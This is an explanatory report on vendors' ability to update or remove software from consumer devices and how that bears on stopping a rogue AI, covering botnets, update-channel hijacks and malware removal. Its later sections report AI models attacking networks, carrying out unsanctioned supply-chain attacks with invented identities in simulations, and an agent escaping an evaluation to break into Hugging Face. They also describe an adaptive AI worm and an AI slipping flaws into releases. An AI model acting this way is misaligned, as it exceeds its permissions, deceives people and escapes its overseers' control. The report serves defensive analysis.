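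Chinese manufacturers therefore have the same powers over these phones that Google has over certified ones. To act against an AI program on them, a government would need several Chinese companies to cooperate, and probably the Chinese government too. Google can reach most phones that these companies sell abroad, because those are usually certified.

### BADBOX 2.0

The BADBOX 2.0 botnet consisted of devices that Google could not control. Google (2025) said the botnet had infected more than 10 million uncertified devices. Criminals had put malware on the devices before customers bought them, and used them for large-scale advertising fraud and other crimes. The devices included tablets, TV boxes, projectors and in-car entertainment systems, according to TechNadu's *Google Sues Operators Behind BadBox 2.0 Botnet Infecting 10 Million Android Devices*.

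Google updated Play Protect to block apps associated with the Badbox 2.0 botnet. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet*, this kept the malware off devices that run Google's services, but the ten million infected devices did not have Play Protect. Google's advertising staff also acted against the botnet's ad fraud. This could make the infected devices less profitable, even though Google could not access them.

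Google had to go to court to interfere with the botnet. In a New York lawsuit announced in July 2025, it sought to block the botnet's control servers and seize its domains. An infected TV box that can't contact those servers receives no new commands, but the malware is still on it. A factory reset may not remove it, because the reset restores the system software that came with the box, and on many of these devices that software already contained the malware.

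Researchers had tried a similar measure before the lawsuit, and by March 2025 they had taken over several of the botnet's domains and cut off about 500,000 devices, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The FBI later reported that the botnet was growing again because people kept buying infected products and connecting them to the internet. Google could not stop shops from selling these products or repair those already sold.

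### Kimwolf and the proxy networks

Another botnet, Kimwolf, spread through similar devices in late 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the security company Synthient could see more than 2 million infected devices, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security. XLab, a Chinese research team that took over one of the botnet's control domains, put the number at 1.8 million in *Kimwolf Exposed*. SecurityWeek cautioned that nobody knew the botnet's actual size because internet providers often change the addresses of home connections. *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026), by Thailand's government cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, described the boxes as uncertified.

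Other organizations took down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times, and its developers responded by making the system harder to disrupt. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version with a function the developers had added in response to takedowns in December 2025.

Kimwolf reached many of its victims through residential proxy networks. These networks let paying customers send traffic through other people's home connections, which hides its origin. Their operators need code running on millions of home devices. Some of it comes preinstalled on TV boxes, and some is hidden in apps that people install themselves.

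On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. It used legal action to seize domains that controlled the network's devices, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Play Protect also began removing and blocking apps that contained IPIDEA's code (Paganini, *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks*, 2026). Cybersecurity Help's *Google disrupts one of the world’s largest residential proxy networks IPIDEA* linked the network to BADBOX 2.0 and Kimwolf.

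Dubois's *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that IPIDEA would probably lose more than nine million devices. The forecast covers devices the operators would no longer control, so it doesn't show how many Google would clean. Google could remove the app responsible from a certified phone, but on an uncertified TV box it could only try to cut the connection to the operators.

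Google and the FBI took similar action in July 2026 against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices. NetNut's operators controlled its malware through Google accounts and services, so Google could disable them. Play Protect warned owners of certified devices and disabled apps that contained NetNut's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that NetNut lost millions of devices as a result, and that after the IPIDEA action, proxy operators who had lost devices bought capacity from competitors and continued as resellers.

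### Windows 10 after the end of support

Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Estimates of how many PCs still run it vary widely. Statcounter's figure for August 2026 was 30.14 percent of desktop Windows systems, according to DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%*, an automatically generated Chinese news item. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) gave 16.9 percent in July. The lower figure may cover a different set of PCs.

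If each of Microsoft's billion Windows 11 users had one PC, these shares would mean that 200 million to 440 million PCs run Windows 10. The move to Windows 11 seems to have stalled. Hale reported that it was slowing, and IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026) reported that Windows 11's share on Statcounter fell by almost a percentage point in July.

Many of these PCs can still get security fixes if their owners enroll in Microsoft's Extended Security Updates program, which was due to end in October 2026. Microsoft extended it by a year by editing a support page, without an announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* now gives the end date as 12 October 2027, and owners can enroll until then.

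Consumers can enroll a PC in Windows 10 Extended Security Updates (ESUs) if it runs the last version of Windows 10 and they have a Microsoft account. Enrollment is free for owners who sync their PC settings with Microsoft, and others can pay $30 or use 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points. In the European Economic Area, signing in with a Microsoft account is enough for free enrollment, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*. Businesses have a separate program. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many PCs are enrolled, so it is unclear how many get no fixes.

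A PC outside the program no longer gets fixes for newly discovered flaws in Windows, but Microsoft can still reach it. Microsoft has said it will keep supplying Defender's malware rules for Windows 10 until October 2028, so it could use Defender to detect and remove software on these PCs. It could also choose to send them a fix. It released one for Windows XP in May 2017, three years after ending support, when the WannaCry attack was locking people's files and demanding a ransom. The number of unsupported Windows 10 PCs therefore overstates the gap in Microsoft's reach, provided their owners haven't disabled updates or Defender.

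### Linux computers

Linux is a free operating system that many organizations distribute in their own versions, such as Ubuntu and Debian. In June 2026, Linux had 4.39 percent of desktop use worldwide and Windows had 56.55 percent, according to Statcounter figures cited in Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share*.

Statcounter's estimate of Linux's share of desktop use in North America almost doubled in a month, from 5.52 percent in June to 10.65 percent in July. Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* points out that in June Statcounter could not identify the operating system behind 9.24 percent of the region's desktop use. That unidentified share then shrank, so most of the increase may have come from reclassifying computers that already ran Linux.

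Apple, Google and Microsoft can't update Linux or delete programs from it, though Microsoft has some influence over startup through Secure Boot. The organizations that publish the main versions of Linux sign their own updates, and Ubuntu installs security fixes automatically by default. These organizations could use updates to block a program, but an owner can change or remove any part of the system, including the part that installs updates.

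Linux probably matters more for stopping an AI than its 4 percent share of desktops suggests. It is popular with programmers and with people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, so its share of their machines may be much higher.

### Routers and other household devices

People's homes contain billions of routers, cameras, video recorders and similar devices, most of which run software from their own manufacturers. Apple and Google can update the speakers and other household products they make, but they have no update channel to another company's router. The manufacturer may have one, and internet providers can often manage the routers they supply. When a manufacturer stops supporting a product, there may be nobody left who can fix it.

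The Mozi botnet appeared in 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and other household devices. It had no central server, and each infected device spread the malware to others. In late 2023 someone sent the botnet an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Researchers suspect that either Mozi's authors or the Chinese authorities sent it.

The Mozi botnet survived its takedown. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored it for ten months from March 2025. They recorded attacks by infected devices on internet addresses set up for the purpose, and queried infected devices for their lists of other members. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, compared with about 17,000 a day in an earlier study from 2022, before the takedown. The difference is approximate because the counts rely on internet addresses and come from different studies.

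The malware was still spreading through the same old flaws, which deleting it from a router does not fix.

Most routers and cameras have too little memory to run a large AI model, but an AI could use household devices like these to relay its traffic, as the proxy networks do. No operating system vendor could stop the relaying on the devices themselves.

### Devices that are offline or have updates turned off

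An offline computer gets no new instructions from its vendor until it reconnects. An AI on a computer that stays offline can keep running, but it can't copy itself over the internet or control other machines. A computer that is online but cut off from its vendor is harder to deal with. Its owner can block the vendor's servers on the computer or on the home router, and the vendor can't distinguish this from a computer that is switched off.

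Nobody seems to have a good count of devices whose owners have turned off updates. The share of devices still running an old version is at best an upper limit, because it includes those that can't run the new one and those whose owners are slow to update. Turning off system updates leaves some of the vendor's other powers intact. For example, Google can still update Play services on most certified phones, and Apple can still send malware rules to Macs through iCloud. To cut off the vendor completely, an owner has to find and block each of these channels.

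### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Researchers first detected it in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited. In January 2009, about a third of computers still lacked the fix.

The Conficker worm disabled Windows updates, popular antivirus programs and several Windows security services on the PCs it infected, and blocked access to well-known security websites. Microsoft normally delivered its fix and its monthly removal tool through Windows Update, so an infected PC would not receive them unless someone intervened. A later version also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect PCs that had the fix.

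Infected PCs checked a changing set of internet domains for instructions every day. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers, including Microsoft, registered or blocked most of these domains. The attackers lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it. The infected PCs kept trying to contact the domains, and the servers now running there recorded each attempt.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used these records, which ran from February 2009 to September 2014, to measure how quickly people in 62 countries cleaned up their PCs. They counted the average number of different internet addresses per hour, because the same PC could appear under several addresses over a longer period. An hourly count misses PCs that are switched off, but it still shows how fast the total is rising or falling.

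In most countries the number of infected PCs peaked around the end of 2010, two years after Microsoft's fix. It then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described this decline with the formula

N(t) = H × e^(−γt)

where N(t) is the number of infected PCs t weeks after the peak, H is the number at the peak, and γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, which gives a fall of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent a year. At that rate the number of infected PCs takes about a year and a half to halve, and almost five years to fall by 90 percent. It fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million PCs still had the worm.

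Countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia had national programs in which internet providers warned the owners of infected PCs and helped clean them. The researchers found no evidence that these countries got rid of Conficker faster than others. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, and that others cleaned their PCs but were soon reinfected.

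Software piracy was a much better predictor of how badly Conficker hit a country. In the study, countries one standard deviation above the average rate of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections at the peak, per user of a vulnerable version of Windows, as countries one standard deviation below it, after allowing for technological development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned updates off because they feared an update would disable their copy, although Microsoft said it sent security fixes to pirated copies too. This fits the pattern, but a comparison between countries can't prove it was the reason.

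In many countries, PCs infected with Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows that the worm could infect. The owners of infected PCs were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade or replace a computer. The study can't separate the effect of the worm interfering with updates from the effect of owners having already turned updates off.

Nobody was defending Conficker for most of this period, so malware with an active operator might last longer. But Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because the attackers had lost control of it. Providers and governments might try harder to remove malware they considered an immediate danger.

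### When malware controls the machine

The programs that download updates, scan files and check blocklists run on the computer itself, so malware with administrator rights may be able to switch them off, as Conficker did. Malware that controls the kernel can also give these programs false information, so that a scanner finds nothing wrong or the computer reports that it is up to date when it isn't.

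Hardware-checked startup limits malware's ability to stop a device from following the vendor's instructions. An iPhone will not start an operating system that malware has altered, and a restart clears changes that malware made only to the running copy in memory. Any system that starts is therefore one Apple signed, and it will follow Apple's instructions unless malware takes control again.

This protection takes effect only at a restart, and it covers the operating system but not every program on the device. Conficker, for example, ran as a background service that Windows started, so a check of the bootloader and kernel would have found nothing wrong. A genuine but outdated system can also pass the check, and malware can then exploit the same flaw again.

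An iPhone's read-only startup code can have flaws, and Apple can't fix them on existing phones. In 2019 a researcher published one that affected iPhones from the 4s to the X. An attacker has to connect the phone to a computer by cable to use it, so it is of little use for spreading malware over the internet. The attacker also has to repeat the process after each restart.

Startup checks are only as trustworthy as the company that signs the system. If a TV box manufacturer ships a system that contains malware, the box will accept the malware as genuine and may even block its removal. Owners can also weaken the checks by turning off Secure Boot on a PC or by installing a different operating system on some Android phones.

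Some devices can use a key protected by the hardware to prove to a remote server which operating system they started. Banking apps on Android use such a service to refuse to run on altered phones. A vendor could similarly deny its online services to a device it can't repair, but this would not stop programs already running on the device.

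## Faulty updates and hijacked update channels

A device installs any update that arrives through its update channel and passes its checks, so anyone who gains control of the channel can reach every device that uses it. The security company Eye Security used such control for a good purpose in October 2026, when it sent more than two million updates to disable the updater in Time4Popcorn, a version of the film-streaming program Popcorn Time, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026). The updater could install unverified code with elevated privileges, so a criminal with the same access could have built a botnet.

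A vendor's own mistakes travel just as far as an attacker's code.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike is a security company, not an operating system vendor. Its Falcon program, used mostly by businesses, watches computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, where it starts early and malware can't easily switch it off.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its Falcon program on its own staff's computers and then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose which of their machines got a new version first. Its rapid updates to detection rules had none of these safeguards, according to The Stack. CrowdStrike treated the rules as data and sent them to all its customers at once.

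On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two new rules for its Falcon security software, meant to detect attacks that misuse a Windows feature for passing data between programs. Rules of this type covered 21 pieces of information about each event, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the item from memory outside the data. Because this happened inside the kernel, Windows crashed. The Hacker News (2024) called the mismatch between 21 and 20 items the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash.

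An automated validator should have rejected the rule, but a bug let it through. CrowdStrike said it had trusted the validator, a stress test completed in March, and the good record of four earlier rules of the same type.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but it included computers that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on.

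Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already received it. Falcon starts with Windows, so many of them crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they usually also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that on 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of Windows computers connected to the company's service was about 99 percent of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so recovery was close to complete.

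CrowdStrike then improved its automated tests and added further deployment stages, with checks between them, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The company also gave customers more control over when their computers receive new rules.

Microsoft's main change was quick machine recovery, a feature it added to Windows 11 in 2025. If a PC repeatedly fails to start, the feature opens a small recovery system, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft. This would spare many owners a manual repair, and it extends Microsoft's reach to PCs on which Windows no longer runs. Microsoft also began requiring the security companies in its partner program to release updates in stages, and started testing a way for their products to work outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole computer.

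### Flame and the forged Microsoft certificate

Flame was spying malware that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It could spread from one infected computer to others on the same local network by posing as Microsoft's update service. Windows required updates to have a signature that traced back to Microsoft, so it should have rejected the fake one.

Flame's makers obtained such a signature through an obscure Microsoft licensing service for businesses. The service issued certificates meant only to show that a company had paid for its software. Microsoft had mistakenly set them up so that some versions of Windows also accepted them for signing programs.

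Newer versions of Windows were stricter, so the attackers also exploited a weakness in MD5, the formula that the licensing service used to compute hashes. An issuer signs the hash of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. The attackers prepared a certificate that Microsoft's service would sign and another with the same hash that let them sign code. Researchers had publicly demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, but the service was still using MD5 four years later.

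The attackers could now sign code as Microsoft, but they did not control its update servers, so they had to get into each victim's local network first. This limited the number of infections, which the security company Kaspersky estimated at about a thousand computers. Microsoft issued an emergency update in June 2012 that withdrew trust from the certificates involved, and then restricted Windows Update to signatures from a certificate authority that it used for nothing else.

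### ASUS and SolarWinds

The Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS installs a program on its PCs that fetches updates from ASUS, separately from Windows Update. Between June and November 2018, attackers used ASUS's servers to distribute a version of this program that contained malware and carried a genuine ASUS signature.

Kaspersky discovered the ASUS attack in January 2019. It found the malware on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers and estimated that the malware had reached over a million people in all. The malware carried a list of about 600 network adapter addresses, each identifying one computer. It downloaded a second program onto the computers on the list and did nothing noticeable on the rest, which helps explain why nobody caught it for months. ASUS released a clean version in March 2019 and added further checks to its updater.

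In December 2020, the US government ordered its agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' network management products. Attackers had been inside the company's systems since 2019 and had altered the process that turns source code into a finished program. Anyone reading the source code would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the altered program with its own certificate, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). About 18,000 customers installed the update. The US government later said that the attackers went on to break into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

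In both cases the attackers used a channel that served a very large number of devices to reach a small number of targets. An attacker who sent harmful code to every device at once would do more damage but would be discovered much sooner.

### Hijackings in 2025 and 2026

From June 2025, attackers redirected some users of Notepad++, a free Windows text editor popular with programmers, to servers that offered malicious updates. They first did this by breaking into the server that hosted the project's website. After losing that access on 2 September, they used stolen internal credentials to continue until 2 December, according to Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates*. Several researchers suspected a group working for the Chinese government.

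The attackers who hijacked Notepad++ updates chose their victims carefully. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organizations and said those he had talked to had interests in East Asia. The attackers did not have to steal a signing key, because the updater did too little to verify what it downloaded, according to TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers*. The project has since moved to another hosting company and tightened the updater's checks.

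Attackers in another campaign avoided attention by keeping each attack short. *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in October 2026 that they had replaced the Windows backup program's update files for only five to ten minutes at a time. Computers that checked for updates in those minutes received a program that gave the attackers access to them. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) also described several such periods. If a program checks for updates once a day at a random time, a ten-minute attack reaches about 0.7 percent of its users.

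The next month, an attacker took over updates for cPGuard, a security program for web hosting companies, and sent malicious code to nearly 3,000 servers, according to Zorz's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026).

These channels all belonged to smaller companies or projects. Nobody has publicly documented a takeover of the servers that Apple, Google or Microsoft use to update their operating systems, and Flame remains the closest known case. But an ordinary Windows PC also has updaters from its manufacturer and from the makers of many of its programs. These often run with administrator rights, so an attacker who captures just one of them can control the PC.

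A hijacker may also be able to lock out the real vendor by disabling the update channel, as Conficker did, or by making the device trust a different key.

### Defenses and the delay they add

In 2022 a Google researcher found malware signed with keys that Samsung, LG and other manufacturers used for core Android software. Vendors can protect a signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the key. The module adds only seconds to a release and stops an intruder from copying the key, but it will sign anything that an authorized computer submits, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) likewise notes that checking only for a valid signature did not protect SolarWinds customers.

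A vendor can also require several people to approve each release with separate keys. Suppose that a release needs three of five keys, and that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing each one. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so the chance of getting at least three is approximately

10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five people use the same compromised software, or approve the same tampered file because it came from their own build system, five signers are little better than one. Gathering the approvals might take minutes if people are on call, and much longer if each of them examines the release.

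A public log of releases makes it harder to attack an update channel in secret. The vendor publishes a hash of every release in the log, which nobody can alter unnoticed, and devices can refuse an update that isn't in it. Google keeps such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones. An attacker with a stolen signing key would have to leave evidence in the log, as would a vendor secretly ordered by a government to sign a special version for one suspect's phone. Adding an entry takes seconds or minutes, but someone still has to notice that it doesn't belong there, and by then many devices may have installed the update.

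Reproducible builds are the best defense against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Developers set up their software so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. If an independent build differs from the official one, somebody has interfered with one of them. A second build of a whole operating system may take hours, but it can run alongside the first. Outsiders can't check most of Windows or iOS this way, because Microsoft and Apple keep much of the source code secret, but either company could compare builds from two separate systems of its own.

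Reproducible builds don't help if the malicious code is already in the files that everyone builds from. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, hid a backdoor in its releases after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the affected library. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his computer were taking half a second longer than usual.

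Staged rollout limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged rollout is much less useful against malware like the ASUS program, which had no visible effect on almost all the computers it reached. An attacker who controls the release servers may also be able to skip the stages.

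Staged rollout is also the slowest of these defenses. Apple takes weeks to roll out a new iOS version, which would be too slow in an emergency, so vendors send malware rules and urgent fixes through faster channels with fewer checks. CrowdStrike's faulty update came through such a channel, as did the Defender rules that deleted DigiCert's root certificates in April 2026. The updates vendors most want to use against fast-moving malware are therefore also the most likely to go wrong. A short first stage seems a reasonable compromise. An hour's trial would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, and would add little delay when many devices check for new rules only once a day.

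### What capable AI changes

An attacker who wants to hijack a large vendor's updates generally has to break into a well-defended company network. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published evidence that AI models can now do this without help in some conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

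The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it, and they had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defenses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen similar behavior on its earlier test networks.

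Several conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to intrusions, although automated protection was running. Some of Windows' defenses against password theft were off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security fixes. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. But AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

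The exercise shows that capable AI has made the first part of an attack like the one on SolarWinds much cheaper. It did not involve signing keys, release approvals or an update server, so it provides no direct evidence that a model could get a false update through the release process at Apple or Microsoft. Smaller software companies are at greater risk at first. An attacker who can attempt a break-in for a few hundred dollars can afford to try many, and some of these companies have updaters on millions of PCs.

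AISI has also tested whether a model would attack software suppliers without being asked to. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers told GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another AI simulated everything the model could see and do, so no real systems were at risk. AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity. The model carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented identities to deceive developers and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, much as the XZ Utils attacker had done over two years. It did this more often than the two earlier OpenAI models that AISI tested.

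AI systems have also attacked real software suppliers. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the agent gained limited permission to change source code and tried to start the automated process that builds and tests software. The attempt failed, and no altered software reached the public. If the attempt had succeeded, the agent might have reached far more computers than it had broken into. The paper recommends isolated build computers and short-lived access credentials.

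AI may also weaken digital security by exposing flaws in the cryptography behind it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms approved by the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both, so the statement does not show that anyone can forge an operating system update.

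If a signature algorithm used for updates failed, an attacker could do what Flame's makers did, but without relying on a vendor's mistake. Vendors would have to move every device to a new algorithm, which would be harder on some devices than others. The key in an iPhone's Boot ROM, for example, is part of the chip. The move could also be slow and incomplete, as when Microsoft took about three years to replace its Secure Boot certificates and still missed some PCs. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

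### AI in the vendors' own release process

Vendors already use AI to write the software they distribute. In April 2025 Nadella said AI had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of Microsoft's projects, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI suggestions played a part in well over 30 percent of his company's new code. These shares are almost certainly higher now. They cover the companies' code in general, so they don't show how much of Windows or Android comes from AI.

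Microsoft uses machine learning to time Windows upgrades, but beyond that, none of the three vendors appears to have published how often an AI system approves or releases updates without a person's decision.

If an AI with access to the release process were acting against its developers' wishes, it could add a subtle flaw to the code without having to break in, and the vendor would then sign and distribute the code as usual. Human reviewers might miss the flaw, especially if AI produces code faster than they can read it. A second AI could help check the code, but if both were copies of the same model, they might share the same blind spots or aims and so could fail together. Vendors can reduce the risk by keeping AI tools away from the signing keys and requiring people to approve each release, though they would lose some of the speed that AI gives them.

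## Removing an AI system from consumer devices

A vendor would need more than a secure update channel to remove a rogue AI from private computers whose owners had never agreed to run it. The DroidDream and Sefnit removals suggest that the vendor would have to notice the program, tell it apart from lawful software, write a rule that identifies it, deliver the rule, close the route by which it got in, and confirm that it is gone. No vendor appears to have done this to an AI that was spreading by itself, so the evidence comes from ordinary malware, laboratory tests and security products for businesses.

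### Which machines matter

A capable AI model needs a lot of memory and fast arithmetic, which a home PC usually gets from its graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to draw images for games. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag might be longer.

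Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has no newer estimate for gaming cards. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months for open-weight models of any size. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. Many of the best open-weight models are much too large for one gaming card.

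Most phones and laptops can't run such a model, but an AI could still use them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that ran an open-weight model on a single GPU and spread through an isolated network of 33 machines. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the program that carried out attacks, which got its instructions from one of the GPU machines. A vendor could therefore disrupt such a worm most by cleaning the GPU machines first, although the programs on weaker machines might connect to another GPU machine.

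According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a leading AI company's model acting on its own initiative would also have to copy its parameters out of the company's servers or recreate them, and might need specialized hardware to run.

### Noticing the AI

Vendors often learn of malware when an owner or a scanner sends in a sample. An owner might notice an AI running on a home PC if it slowed down games, made the fans run constantly or raised the electricity bill. It would be harder to notice if it ran only while the owner was away.

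The worm that Guan and colleagues built left consistent traces, such as repeated use of the same stolen credentials across machines. The researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection.

Security companies already search for AI on business computers. CrowdStrike, for example, sells a tool that automatically finds language models and related software on employees' machines. Microsoft could presumably add a similar search to Defender, but that would mean cataloging the AI software on private PCs. Owners might object, as many Android owners did to SafetyCore merely because they suspected it was scanning their photos.

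### Telling it apart from lawful AI

Neither a model file nor the program that loads it is malware in itself. A PC that a rogue AI has taken over may contain the same open-weight model file and program that a hobbyist uses to summarize documents, so Microsoft couldn't simply delete them wherever they appeared.

A rule would have to be based on the difference in how the software arrived, what instructions the model has, and which other machines it contacts. Microsoft made a similar distinction when it removed the Tor service that the Sefnit malware had set up but left other people's copies of Tor alone.

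A rule for removing an AI system would have to avoid disabling lawful AI software, which is widespread. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that CrowdStrike detects more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' devices, with nearly 160 million installations in all. That count leaves out home computers. If a rule wrongly matched one in 10,000 of these installations, it would disable about 16,000 lawful ones.

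It is also hard to identify an AI system for removal by its behavior. AI agents run commands, change files and open private data because their owners want them to, and CrowdStrike says this activity is almost impossible to tell apart from a person's. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became hugely popular within days, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*. People installed it on their own computers and gave it deep access to the system.

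Businesses can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a list of approved agents. In September 2026 CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, which finds the agents running inside a company and shuts down any that its security team has not approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Households have no security team to keep such a list. Windows could ask the owner whether they installed a program, but many people would click whichever button dismissed the question, and an AI that controlled the PC might be able to answer for them.

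### Writing and delivering the rule

The closest precedent for a removal rule is one that CrowdStrike offers business customers for the AI agent OpenClaw. The rule searches running programs, background services and the usual installation folders for the agent, then removes it and its settings from any machine that has it. This should work well on OpenClaw, which has a known name and does not conceal itself.

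A rogue AI that can write software might change its own program each time it copies itself. The vendor would then need a broad rule to detect it, which would also catch more lawful software. The vendor could limit the harm by first stopping suspected programs and deleting them only after its analysts have checked the results.

Vendors can deliver a malware rule to most connected computers within about a day, but a patch for the flaw that let the AI in would take longer. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, as one of the faster patching arrangements. The paper reports that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

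### Closing the entry route

If a machine still has the weakness that let the AI in, the AI can come back after the vendor removes it. An ordinary worm such as WannaCry carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can't infect a machine that has the right patches. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested instead examined each machine, worked out an attack for it, and tried something else if the attack failed.

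In 15 seven-day trials, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws made public after the model's training ended. A vendor that patched one of these flaws would have closed only one of many routes. Some of the others, such as weak passwords and careless settings, are not faults in the vendor's software.

The test network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one known weakness, could be reached from every other, and ran no antivirus software. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to reason at length about each machine. That delay would give a vendor time to send out at least one malware rule. The researchers expect the worm to spread faster as hardware and models improve.

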